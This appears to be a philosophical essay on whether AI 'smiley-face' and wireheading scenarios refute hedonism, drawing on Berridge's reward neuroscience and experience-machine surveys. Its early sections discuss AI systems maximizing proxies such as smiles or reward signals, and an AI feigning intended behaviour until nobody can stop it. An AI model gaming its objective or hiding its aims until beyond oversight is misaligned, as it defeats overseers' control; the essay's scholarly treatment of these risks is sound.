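If the repellent worlds contain little pleasure, hedonists can keep their theory without explaining away people's revulsion. In many stories about AI, the machine maximizes only a proxy, such as smiles, which utilitarians don't equate with welfare.

Hedonists can then deny premise 1, that their theory ranks the repellent world best. Let W be the total of pleasure minus pain in a world, and P the quantity that the machine maximizes. The repellent world has the highest P, but premise 1 is true only if it also has the highest W. Suppose P counts smiles and, with invented numbers, life on Earth scores 100 on both measures. A galaxy of smiling dolls might score a trillion on P but 0 on W, because dolls feel nothing. Hedonistic utilitarianism then ranks the galaxy of dolls below life on Earth, as its critics do.

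### Smiles and smiley-faces

The best known of these stories began as a serious proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2001) argued that no set of laws could control a machine much more intelligent than its makers, because it would look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines an unconditional love for all human beings instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, so that human happiness reinforced the machine's behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard warned that a machine that maximized only average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, and he recommended a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

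Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought such a machine would be fatal. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers on a mailing list, he wrote that its values would be satisfied by quintillions of microscopic mannequins, or by "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people euphoric. He thought nobody would notice anything wrong until the machine had the power to replace us. By 2006, in a draft book chapter, he had replaced the mannequins with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces that fill the galaxy.

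Hibbard answered in 2003 that a truly intelligent machine would look further ahead than that. It would build a model of the world in which human happiness is linked to a loving family, friends, enough food, freedom and worthwhile work, and it would act on that model. He offered himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivates him but has never made him consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

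Hibbard's example undermines his argument. A recording wouldn't satisfy him because he cares about his wife and takes her voice as evidence of how she is. If the sound itself were one of his basic values, as sounds and faces are for his machine, a good recording would satisfy him, and an accurate model of the world would help him find one.

Hibbard (2006) added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which tiny smiley-faces would certainly not fool. He had a point about accuracy, and his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reported that computers beat people at recognizing faces in some tests. But Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the problem would arise even if the machine were not fooled. The makers don't hand the machine its code and ask it to check whether the code does what they intended. "The AI *is* the code,"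 he wrote. While the machine is still weak, it cannot fill a galaxy with tiny faces, so its trainers never show it that outcome and mark it as a mistake. Once it can, so many smiles outweigh the trainers' frowns. The machine may distinguish a picture from a person perfectly well and still pursue both, just as someone can tell saccharin from sugar and enjoy either.

Yudkowsky did not prove that a learning machine must end up with the shallow value. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular algorithm. Hibbard had also moved on to a design in which the recognizer never stops learning and is continually corrected by those it currently recognizes as human. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He argued that the corrections would help while real people were making them, but if the machine ever came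 to recognize mannequins as human, it would accept corrections from them too.

Whether Hibbard or Yudkowsky was right about the engineering matters a great deal to everyone, but neither answer refutes utilitarianism. If Hibbard was right, the machine makes people happy. If Yudkowsky was right, it fills the galaxy with pictures that feel nothing, and a hedonist counts the loss of every human pleasure as a catastrophe. Euphoride is harder for a hedonist to dismiss, because people who took it might really be happy. The same is true of a flaw that Hibbard later found in his proposal. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, concedes that the machine would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily, and their satisfaction might then be genuine.

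### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom gave the name "perverse instantiation" to the general pattern, in which an AI achieves the goal its programmers wrote down, but in a way they didn't foresee and would hate. John Danaher describes the main examples in his summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. When they forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them on a "bliss loop".

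One objection is that such an intelligent AI would know what the programmers meant. Bostrom agrees that it might, but its goal is whatever the code specifies. It therefore has no reason to care what they meant, except perhaps to behave as they intended until nobody can stop it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, argues that if programmers can specify "make ten paperclips", they should also be able to specify "and don't kill anyone or disturb the world". This is a fair complaint about stories in which the machine understands half of an instruction and misreads the rest, but it doesn't help with happiness, which is harder to specify than paperclips.

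Maximizing statements of happiness is no safer than maximizing smiles, since a machine can produce them without anybody being happy. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes ELIZA, a simple program that replied to typed messages like a therapist. In the 1970s some users confided in it and found it sensitive. He expected that programs would soon talk so well about enjoying a sunset that listeners would believe they felt something. Chatbots now do this easily, and an AI that maximized such statements could produce them in huge numbers.

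The proxy reply clearly succeeds against the frozen grins, since a person whose face is paralysed in a grin might be terrified. It is less clear whether it succeeds against the bliss loop, where the programmers asked for happiness and the current goes to a part of the brain that people have called a pleasure centre. Whether someone on the loop would be happy is partly a question for neuroscience.

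### What the lever shows

The evidence began when James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had earlier received electrical stimulation deep in the brain, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022). Olds and Milner (1954) then reported the lever experiments on which Smart based his electrode example, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Brief pulses of current kept the rats pressing about as well as natural rewards do, so Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains. Some of Olds's later rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

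The rats' lever-pressing shows that they sought the current, but not that they enjoyed it. A rat would keep pressing if it enjoyed each pulse, but also if each pulse simply triggered an urge for another. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs a sign of pleasure other than seeking behavior.

The neuroscientist Berridge infers what he calls "liking" from facial expressions. Human babies, apes and rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. The experimenters put a little sweet or bitter solution into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to want it or work for it. Berridge calls the pull that a reward and its cues exert on behaviour "wanting". He keeps the quotation marks because both are brain processes that may occur without conscious feeling.

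In the 1980s Berridge and most of his colleagues believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. They therefore expected drugs that block dopamine to make rats react less happily to sugar, but they did not. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions central to reward. These rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but their "liking" reactions to a sweet solution were normal. Their reactions could still change. They gaped at the taste after the experimenters taught them an aversion to it, and a drug that works through other chemical systems increased their "liking".

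The opposite experiment matters more for wireheading. When Berridge and his colleagues used an electrode to make rats' brains release more dopamine, the rats became intensely keen to eat but showed no more "liking" for the food. Similarly, experimenters in the 1960s had found that electrodes rats worked to switch on also made them start eating, drinking or mating when the experimenter turned on the current. Berridge concludes that these electrodes may not have produced much pleasure.

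Injecting opioids and certain other chemicals into the brain's few small "hedonic hotspots" does increase "liking". Each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and the injections can double or triple the normal reaction to sweetness. Dopamine never has this effect, and the same opioid injected just outside a hotspot may increase only "wanting". The hotspots have to work together. If experimenters suppress one while stimulating another, the extra "liking" disappears, though extra "wanting" may remain.

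If the wirehead is in the same state as a rat with a dopamine electrode, the proxy reply succeeds by the hedonist's own standard. The current produces repeated craving with little enjoyment, and it displaces meals and company that the wirehead would have enjoyed, so Bentham would advise against wireheading.

### How far the human evidence goes

Rats' facial expressions are an uncertain guide to what a person would feel, but there are also human studies, most of which use drugs that change brain chemistry instead of electrodes. The table gives results that Berridge collects, both alone and with Robinson.

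| What changed | Wanting | Pleasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs or a diet that reduced the effect of dopamine | People wanted less food, cocaine or heroin | Their ratings of the pleasure stayed the same |
| L-DOPA, which raises dopamine | Bigger surges went with more desire for the drug | Ratings of pleasure did not rise |
| Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine | Some patients became apathetic about rewards | They still gave sugar and milkshakes normal ratings |
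| Newer Parkinson's drugs that mimic dopamine | At least 15% of patients developed compulsions, such as gambling or shopping | The compulsions didn't seem to bring more pleasure |

The opposite test supports the same conclusion. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave people naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, and scanned them while they looked at erotic pictures or symbols of money. Naloxone reduced their pleasure, more for the pictures than for the money. It also reduced activity in several reward regions when the reward arrived, but not while they waited for it.

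People can even work for a reward they don't notice. In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce any pleasure or change in heart rate, and the users said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often.

Brain electrodes have set off strange desires in patients. When doctors first switched on one woman's electrode, she couldn't stop talking, and with further stimulation she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. A man in Germany said he had suddenly realized that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went the next day. Berridge quotes these cases as examples of "wanting" in search of an object. The man's remark, at least, expresses a plan but no intense pleasure.

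The best evidence on the other side comes from the psychiatrist Robert Heath. In an episode that the BBC's *The science of addiction* calls shabby and shameful, Heath tried to "cure" a 24-year-old patient, known as B-19, of depression and of being gay, and gave him a button that sent current into his own brain. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed it some 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when the session ended. Craving could explain the pressing and the protest as well as joy could. But Heath also reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, and craving alone doesn't explain the warmth.

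Berridge told the BBC that the current made B-19 very sexually aroused, with a compulsion to masturbate. This doesn't settle whether the stimulation produced pleasure or only craving, because arousal is a craving that many people enjoy. The report is weak evidence, since it comes from a single patient through a doctor who was hoping for a cure, but it gives some reason to doubt that stimulation produces only craving.

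A January 2026 review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, still holds the theory's main claim that dopamine systems produce "wanting" and different circuits produce "liking". *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats wanting without liking as unusual in daily life and often the result of artificial interference with dopamine. A wire in the brain is that kind of interference, so this qualification barely weakens the hedonist's case.

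The classic electrodes probably produced much more craving than pleasure, at least in rats. Drug studies support the same separation between craving and pleasure in people, but the direct evidence about electrodes in people is limited to a few unusual cases. All of this evidence concerns particular brain regions. Smart stipulated that his electrode operator enjoys himself, so a hedonist who cites Berridge against Smart is answering a different case.

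### When the pleasure is real

An engineer could use Berridge's work to see where the early electrodes went wrong and where to place new ones. The hotspots are fragile, but a capable maximizer could stimulate all of them at once. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, report that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuits in people, which suggests that the brain uses a common currency for them. If so, the maximizer wouldn't need separate methods for the pleasures of music, food and friendship.

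This gives the two definitions of pleasure in Muehlhauser and Helm quite different standing. An AI that maximizes anything functioning as a reward signal is maximizing a proxy, and the evidence on dopamine shows how much such a signal can differ from enjoyment. Their other definition, the "gloss" that hotspots add to sensations, comes from Berridge's own research. In the rat experiments, the hotspots magnified the reaction to something sweet, so the maximizer might have to supply a sensation as well, though the feeling of lying on the ground might be enough.

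Even the gloss could turn out to be a stand-in. Berridge describes an experiment in which faces flashed on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice them. Thirsty people who had "seen" happy faces poured themselves more of a drink and would pay more for it than after neutral faces, though their ratings of their own mood hadn't changed. If a positive reaction can occur without a feeling, a machine could maximize the reaction and leave out the feeling, which is the part hedonists care about. It is also awkward that the evidence for the gloss in rats is a facial expression, the same sort of thing that Hibbard wanted his machines to recognize. An expression can be a good instrument in a laboratory, where nobody is trying to produce as many of them as possible, and still be a disastrous goal. (How much damage a small error in the measure does is a separate question.)

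Suppose the maximizer does not make this mistake. It fills the universe with Muehlhauser and Helm's tiny minds on their endless loops, and each mind consciously feels the most intense pleasure possible, without craving or pain. P and W are now the same quantity, so the world with the highest P also has the highest W. Premise 1 is therefore true, and the proxy reply no longer applies.

Everything King Midas touched turned to real gold, including his dinner, and his trouble was that he wanted other things too. Someone who is sold gilded lead has a different complaint, that he didn't get gold. A hedonist can likewise complain that smiley-faces, and probably the effects of Olds's lever, are a poor stand-in for welfare, but can't say the same of the endless loop.

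A hedonist might refuse to suppose that such tiny minds feel bliss. Perhaps no mind that small can feel anything, and, as Berridge notes, neuroscientists disagree about whether consciousness depends on the cortex or on structures beneath it. This uncertainty is an excellent reason not to build hedonium, since the builder might destroy everything that feels pleasure and put nothing in its place, but it is a weaker answer to the philosophical objection. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only good wherever it occurs, so they must still judge a world in which tiny minds do feel bliss, however unlikely that world is. They can call it the best world and blame our revulsion on bias, or they can follow Mill and say that its pleasures are of a low kind. Neither defence relies on the claim that the examples maximize a poor stand-in for welfare.

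### Whether "misspecified" explains anything

Critics can also object to how the proxy reply handles the cases it does answer. Whenever a utilitarian goal has dreadful results, its defender says that someone specified the goal badly. If the defender can say this about every dreadful result, the theory seems safe from counterexamples only because it no longer has any content.

Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer*, an outline for an encyclopedia-style article, sketches how such a retreat might go. The defender starts with smiling faces, then moves to pleasure, happiness, and "true happiness", and finally tells the AI to "do what I mean". At each step it gets harder to say that the AI should *just* do this. The last instruction is very safe from counterexamples because any bad result is by definition not what the speaker meant, but for the same reason it gives no information about which results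 are good.

Hibbard made a similar charge against Yudkowsky in 2003. He wrote that the mannequin argument would work against any "grounded" definition of value, meaning roughly one tied to something a machine can observe. Yudkowsky's institute had avoided the problem by leaving its own supergoal ungrounded, and Hibbard thought this let designers interpret it however they liked. Yudkowsky returned the complaint in 2006, writing that if Hibbard could answer every criticism by promising a better implementation, Yudkowsky could claim that all a safe AI needs is a computer program and treat the choice of program as a detail. Both complaints are fair, because a grounded definition can turn out to be wrong and an ungrounded one can't be tested until somebody specifies it.

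Defenders of this reply can avoid the problem by saying what welfare is before they look at the example. Suppose a follower of Bentham says that the bliss loop went wrong because the current produced craving, and only pleasure counts. Evidence that the people on the loop were enjoying it would prove her wrong, and she would have to admit that their lives were going well. Now suppose someone else says that the loop isn't "real happiness" but can say only that real happiness wouldn't look like that. No discovery about the people on the loop could count against his view, and when he says "misspecified," he means little more than that he dislikes the result.

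An AI's programmer needs a stricter definition of happiness. Bostrom points out that computer languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer must define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and memory addresses rather than other high-level words. A follower of Bentham can't supply such a definition, but her theory is still meaningful, since people knew what they meant by pain long before anyone had heard of a neuron. Her theory isn't ready to serve as an AI's goal, though, and anyone who installs a rough version of it is responsible for the ways that version differs from the theory.

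Roff's argument counts against this reply. She argues that utilitarians can't define the good in terms of itself without circularity, so they need a nonmoral signal for it, just as reinforcement learning does. When the signal leaves something out, both go wrong, which she attributes to the internal logic of utilitarianism. But the comparison fails for hedonists. An engineer chooses a reward to track a task, and the reward can be high even when the task is done badly. For Bentham, pleasure is the good itself, so it can't fail to track the good in this way. Roff's argument is stronger when someone tries to act on the theory. Nobody can feel another person's pleasure, so in practice even a hedonist has to rely on faces, words and brain scans.

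Bentham's follower therefore escapes the charge of emptiness by committing herself to pleasure, and she can't take that back when she considers the endless loop. If she then says that true pleasure needs friends, or variety, or a life outside the loop, she may be wise, but she is revising her account of welfare and not correcting the machine's copy of it. Her rivals must also commit to an account first. A preference theorist has to say which preferences count before calling a machine's work misspecified. A list theorist who hasn't decided how much pleasure could make up for the loss of a friend can't yet say whether a machine that traded one for the other made a mistake.

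## Whether refusing the experience machine is a bias: the experiments

For more than thirty years, most philosophers assumed that people would refuse Nozick's experience machine, and would do so because they value reality. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), the philosopher Dan Weijers names more than two dozen authors who treated the case as a knockdown argument against hedonism and similar theories. Since 2010 a handful of researchers have asked students and online workers about the machine, partly to find out whether people refuse it because they value reality or because they dislike change.

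### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call a preference for the status quo a bias only if it is inappropriate. In one of their examples, experimenters randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap. The gifts were random, so about half the students should have wanted the other one, but about 90% kept what they had. In another example, researchers in California showed the same six combinations of price and reliability to electricity customers with reliable service and to customers with poor service. About 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and only about 6% chose the other group's.

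A preference for the status quo is a bias only if it is "inappropriate". The students may have grown fond of their mugs, which is not irrational. Bostrom and Ord accept this and limit their claim of bias to cases where people wrongly judge an option to be better because it is the existing one. Anyone who says that people refuse the machine out of bias needs to show that these people make this mistake.

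Bostrom and Ord designed their test for the debate about enhancing human intelligence. When people think that raising some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask them about lowering it. If they think that would be bad too, they are committed to the view that the present level is better than any level close to it. In symbols, if V(x) is how good things are at level x, and x₀ is the present level, they believe that for small changes d:

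V(x₀) > V(x₀ + d) and V(x₀) > V(x₀ − d)

Few levels of any quantity have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. People who believe it does therefore need to explain why. They might say that evolution has already tuned the quantity, or that any change would be costly or risky. If they have no good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

For the machine, the quantity could be how much contact with reality we give up for pleasure. You could ask someone who refuses to give up more whether they would like to give up less, for instance by losing a comforting illusion about how much their colleagues like them. If they refuse that too, they need to explain why their present mixture of truth and comfort is the right one. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't tell us much about the machine. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less conclusive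 for very large changes, and moving into a tank for life is a very large change. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

Most experiments on the machine use a different kind of reversal, which Adam Kolber proposed in 1994. He asked readers to imagine that they were already connected to an experience machine and to say whether they would disconnect if it meant losing a good deal of pleasure. His version keeps the two lives roughly the same and changes which one you start in.

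Let r be how much better someone thinks the real life is than the machine life (r is negative if they think it worse), and let b be the extra weight they give to whichever life they have now. Someone who starts in reality stays there if r + b > 0, and someone who starts in the machine leaves it only if r > b. People whose r lies between −b and b therefore stay where they start in both cases.

Suppose that 84 people in 100 would refuse to plug in, but only 50 in 100 would unplug if they were already connected. Then 50 prefer reality wherever they start, 16 prefer the machine wherever they start, and 34 prefer to stay where they are. These figures don't show whether those 34 are making a mistake, because their preference for staying might reflect a bias or a reasonable attachment to particular people.

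### De Brigard's three versions

De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, was the first to test a case like Kolber's. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life has been a computer program. According to wording quoted in a blog post, *a response to experience machine* (2022), anything unpleasant in your life has been "an experiential preface conducive toward a greater pleasure", but you were connected by mistake in place of someone else. You may return to your real life, or stay and forget the conversation.

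De Brigard gave three versions of this story to undergraduates who had not studied philosophy, with about 24 students for each.

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
| --- | --- |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Some summaries, such as Lorenzo Buscicchi's article on the machine in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give only the first figure. The article contrasts it with the large majority who refuse to plug in, and presents the drop as evidence of status quo bias. But an unbiased person could prefer the machine to prison, and Nozick said he was not asking whether the machine would be better than some dreadful alternative. The version with no description is a fairer comparison. In that version 54% chose reality, compared with 84% in Weijers's test of Nozick's case,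 so the drop is 30 points instead of 71. Even this comparison is rough, because the two groups were different students answering differently worded questions.

The samples were also very small. With 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure between about 31% and 69%, so we can't tell whether Monaco made reality more or less attractive. The prison result is clearly lower than the other two.

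The Monaco version is the most interesting because about half the students turned down a rich artist's life that seems to offer both reality and plenty of pleasure. De Brigard concluded that people value their present life even if it is virtual. In a further version, he told students that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% stayed in the machine, compared with 46% when he said nothing about their real life. The difference is in the direction he expected, but it could easily be due to chance. The visitor's speech is also a problem because it suggests that greater pleasure is coming, so some students may have stayed because they expected the machine to be more fun than Monaco.

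The philosopher Basil Smith offered another explanation in 2011. Someone who leaves the machine loses their particular spouse, friends and home, and it isn't irrational to want to keep them. In one version of Smith's own surveys, people would have to start again in reality, and in another, everyone and everything they knew would be recreated outside. Weijers accepts that Smith's results show these losses may make status quo bias appear much stronger in De Brigard's data, though he thinks some bias remains.

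If Smith's explanation is right, people stay for friends who are presumably part of a computer program, since the visitor has just told them that their life is one. They may not have taken this in, or they may value the experience of those friendships whether or not the friends are real, which would roughly fit hedonism.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to design a case that favoured neither side. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), he had already used a case where you learn at a conference that you live in a machine, visit reality, and find that it is slightly duller than the life you know and lacks most of your friends. He reported that far more people chose the machine in this case than in Nozick's, but he based this on his experience of presenting the two cases. This case also makes the machine the status quo.

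For the later study, Weijers handed out surveys in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 chose reality and 13, or 16%, would plug in. Weijers then altered the scenario step by step. *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), a set of conference slides, gives the approximate effect of each change.

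| Change to the scenario | Increase in the share choosing the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's version | 16 points |
| Asking about a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Saying that the stranger has already spent half his life in a machine | 12 points |

The stranger in the final version is called Boris. Without knowing it, he has moved back and forth between reality and a machine all his life, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and on society. The result was 54.5% for the machine. (Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gives the sample as 82, but one of Weijers's notes gives 77, which fits the percentage better,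 since 42 out of 77 is 54.5%.)

The last step in the table is the most direct measure of status quo bias, because it changes only which life counts as Boris's present one. It shifted responses by about 12 percentage points. An earlier round with 217 students produced a gap of the same size, from 48% to 60%. Weijers thinks asking about a stranger also weakens the bias, so one could add the 12 points from that step and attribute up to 24 points to the bias. That is a sizeable effect, but it can't explain why 84% refuse Nozick's machine.

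Weijers concludes that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter. That seems too favorable to hedonism. He told the students that the machine was vastly more enjoyable, that it worked perfectly, and that they should think only of Boris, yet about 45% chose reality. If most people believed that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it, nearly everyone should have chosen the machine.

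The 55% who chose the machine needn't be hedonists either. Rowland describes a view he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, on which contact with reality is good for you but a large amount of pleasure is better. Someone with this view would send Boris to the machine but still think he was losing something. Rowland finds support for it in De Brigard's results, because far more people preferred the machine to prison than to Monaco. A hedonist would also predict that difference, so it is weak evidence for Rowland's view. The students who chose prison are harder for a hedonist to explain, though there were only three of them.

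### People who don't follow the instructions

A survey answer is useful only if the respondent accepted the thought experiment's assumptions. Weijers asked people for their reasons, and 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine gave a reason that ignored the instructions, such as doubt that the machine would work. Another 10% seemed to have imagined something extra, such as a frightening machine. Buscicchi objects that some of these people called the machine unnatural, and that Nozick himself gave its artificiality as a reason for refusing.

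These answers weaken the 84% figure but don't overturn it. If the two groups don't overlap, discarding both removes about 29 of the 66 refusals. That leaves 37 people who refused and 13 who would plug in, so 74% still choose reality. This calculation favors the machine, since it assumes that all 13 followed the instructions perfectly.

Guido Löhr tested philosophers in 2018 and found that failures of imagination affected 46% of those who chose reality, compared with 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote that he or she could not ignore "my husband and son", although participants were told to set such duties aside. The philosophers were also only slightly more consistent than laypeople in their answers to different versions of the case. Buscicchi adds that philosophers have usually learned from textbooks that one ought to refuse, so their agreement about Nozick's case may partly reflect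 their education.

### Reality or particular people

In his 2019 slides, Weijers tries to separate attachment to reality from attachment to people. He asked 140 Americans recruited online to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in the year 2062. Life inside is more enjoyable and free of illness, and includes improved versions of all their favourite people, but nobody else in it is real. 42% said that accepting was best for them. He gave another 101 people a version in which all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and would never be in contact again, and 68% said they would accept.

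The 26-point difference is much larger than chance would explain. Weijers infers that people matter more to us than reality does and that Nozick was wrong about reality's "supreme importance". That is plausible, but it does little to help hedonism. Both groups were offered the same machine, with the same delightful copies of their friends. To accept, the first group would have had to give up real friends for copies that felt better, and the extra refusals suggest that many of them were unwilling to do so. Perhaps some were thinking of duties to their families, which they were supposed to ignore. If they weren't, they were putting the company of certain real people ahead of their own pleasure.

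De Brigard's later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), points to risk aversion as well as status quo bias. It also discusses virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But Second Life is a poor model of Nozick's tank, because its users know that they are in a virtual world and the other characters they meet there usually have real people behind them. If Weijers is right about friends and family, that difference is very important. Second Life might show that people don't mind simulated surroundings, but they could still mind simulated friends and family.

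Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasure without changing what a person perceives. The share of people in favour rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. Part of this rise may come from pills being more familiar, and part probably comes from keeping contact with the world. Buscicchi thinks the pill is a different thought experiment, because people are now choosing between pleasure and feelings that suit their situation.

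He is right about the difference, but that difference makes the study more useful for judging Smart's electrode, whose operator goes about his ordinary life, as someone on the pill would. Almost half the people in the study turned down the pill even though it would not have changed their perception of the world. They may have feared addiction, or thought that one ought to be sad at a funeral. Knowing their reasons would help, because only the second is an objection to hedonism.

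### Lives that feel the same

Nozick's case, Weijers's versions of it and the pill all offer extra pleasure in exchange for something else, so the answers show how people weigh pleasure against other things. Roger Crisp (2006) and Eden Lin (2016) remove the trade-off. In Crisp's version, one person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and shows courage and love. Another has exactly the same experiences in an experience machine. Hedonism about welfare implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, so it is false if the first is even slightly better. Lin argues that status quo bias doesn't arise, because nobody in the story moves from one life to the other.

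Rowland tested a comparison of this kind on 81 people recruited online. He adapted the Boris story so that half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in each place, and he stated several times that Boris would be equally happy whichever he chose. He added that Boris would die if he chose neither, which stops people from treating either life as the default. Of the 81, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight either ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

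Buscicchi thinks a flaw in the design severely undermines this result. A hedonist should say that it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, but Rowland's form had no box for that answer. Rowland replies in a footnote that he asked everyone to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. He adds that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. If all 81 had chosen at random, the chance of 73 or more picking reality would have been less than one in ten trillion.

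This answers the complaint about the missing box quite well, but there is a deeper problem. Hedonists with any doubts about their theory would not choose at random. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the freebie problem. If two lives are equally pleasant and one of them also has something that might be valuable, you may as well take the extra. Let p be your confidence that contact with reality is good for you, v how much good it would do if so, and d the additional pleasure in the machine. The expected advantage of reality is then:

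p·v − d

If d is 0, reality comes out ahead for anyone whose p is above zero. Suppose that v is 20.

| Confidence that reality matters | Advantage of reality at equal pleasure | Advantage if the machine adds 10 units of pleasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 | −9.8 |
| 90% | 18 | 8 |

Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism gives the same answer to Rowland's question as someone who is almost sure it is false. Their answers differ only when choosing reality means giving up some pleasure. The same trick works against other theories. Weijers and Nicholls imagine two lives that satisfy a person's desires equally well, one cheerful and one gloomy. Even a firm believer in preference theory should pick the cheerful one, in case the theory is wrong.

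Lin can reply that he asks which life has more welfare in it, not which life to choose, and that a person who is 99% sure of hedonism should answer that they are probably equal. Weijers and Nicholls think that choosing a life and judging it better are much the same in most cases, but here they seem to differ. The reply helps Lin more than it helps Rowland, who asked what it would be best for Boris to do. Rowland can still point to the written explanations, because people who say that reality matters in itself don't sound like hedonists hedging their bets. The study is therefore fair evidence that most people give reality some value, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

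De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) raise a different doubt about equal-experience cases. Only the real novelist and scientist contributes something to the world, so we may admire that life more and mistake our admiration for a judgement about welfare. Lin's version partly addresses this, since nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine. But readers who are told this may still admire a scientist who made real discoveries.

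A newer experiment, in Arrieta and Bolte's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, addresses the same question without an experience machine. Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, but this works only if people know whether they got what they wanted. Participants in the experiment instead choose for somebody else in cases where that person's beliefs differ from the truth. Arrieta and Bolte classify 42% of participants as treating welfare as independent of the person's beliefs, 22% as treating it as dependent only on those beliefs, and 29% as caring about both the beliefs and the truth.

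So about 71% thought that facts a person may never discover can affect how well that person's life goes. This supports Rowland's finding with a quite different method, one that doesn't involve tanks, electrodes or *The Matrix*. But it is only a rough test of hedonism, because believing something is different from enjoying it. Someone could be classed as caring only about beliefs and still think that an unwelcome true belief is better than a pleasant false one.

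### Why the answers vary so much

The share of people who choose the machine ranges from 16% in Weijers's test of Nozick's case to 42% in his 2019 survey and 68% when friends and family have gone. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, suggests that we have been misreading these answers as intuitions about what is valuable. In his view, people are working out what they would gain and lose in the particular deal on offer, so their answers change with the terms.

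This fits the results better than the idea that people are either hedonists or lovers of reality. The 42% who would plug in and the 58% who would not might share the same values but weigh them slightly differently. It also explains why a small majority for one option means little. Stevenson complains that the early surveys offered only two answers, so we don't know how many people found the choice easy and how many were nearly indifferent.

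Weijers and Nicholls propose a better form of the question. People would read about two strangers whose lives were very different from their own. One spent his whole life in a machine and had very positive experiences, and the other lived in reality and had slightly positive ones. Readers would rate each life from 1 to 10 for how good it was for the person living it. They could give equal ratings, and the size of any gap would show how strongly they felt. Weijers and Nicholls say that unless the vast majority rate the machine life higher, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. The 54.5% who chose the machine for Boris is well short of a vast majority.

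### Pure pleasure for everyone

Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* that the experience machine is a poor test of hedonism because it offers far more than pleasure. Someone in the tank might still pursue beauty or philosophy, and people who accept the machine may be attracted by the adventures. Inglis therefore describes a machine that produces no virtual world, only a constant high like heroin's, and supposes that every sentient being is connected to one. When she asked participants at a Chinese university, "is this a good future that we should desire to achieve?", only 5.3% said yes.

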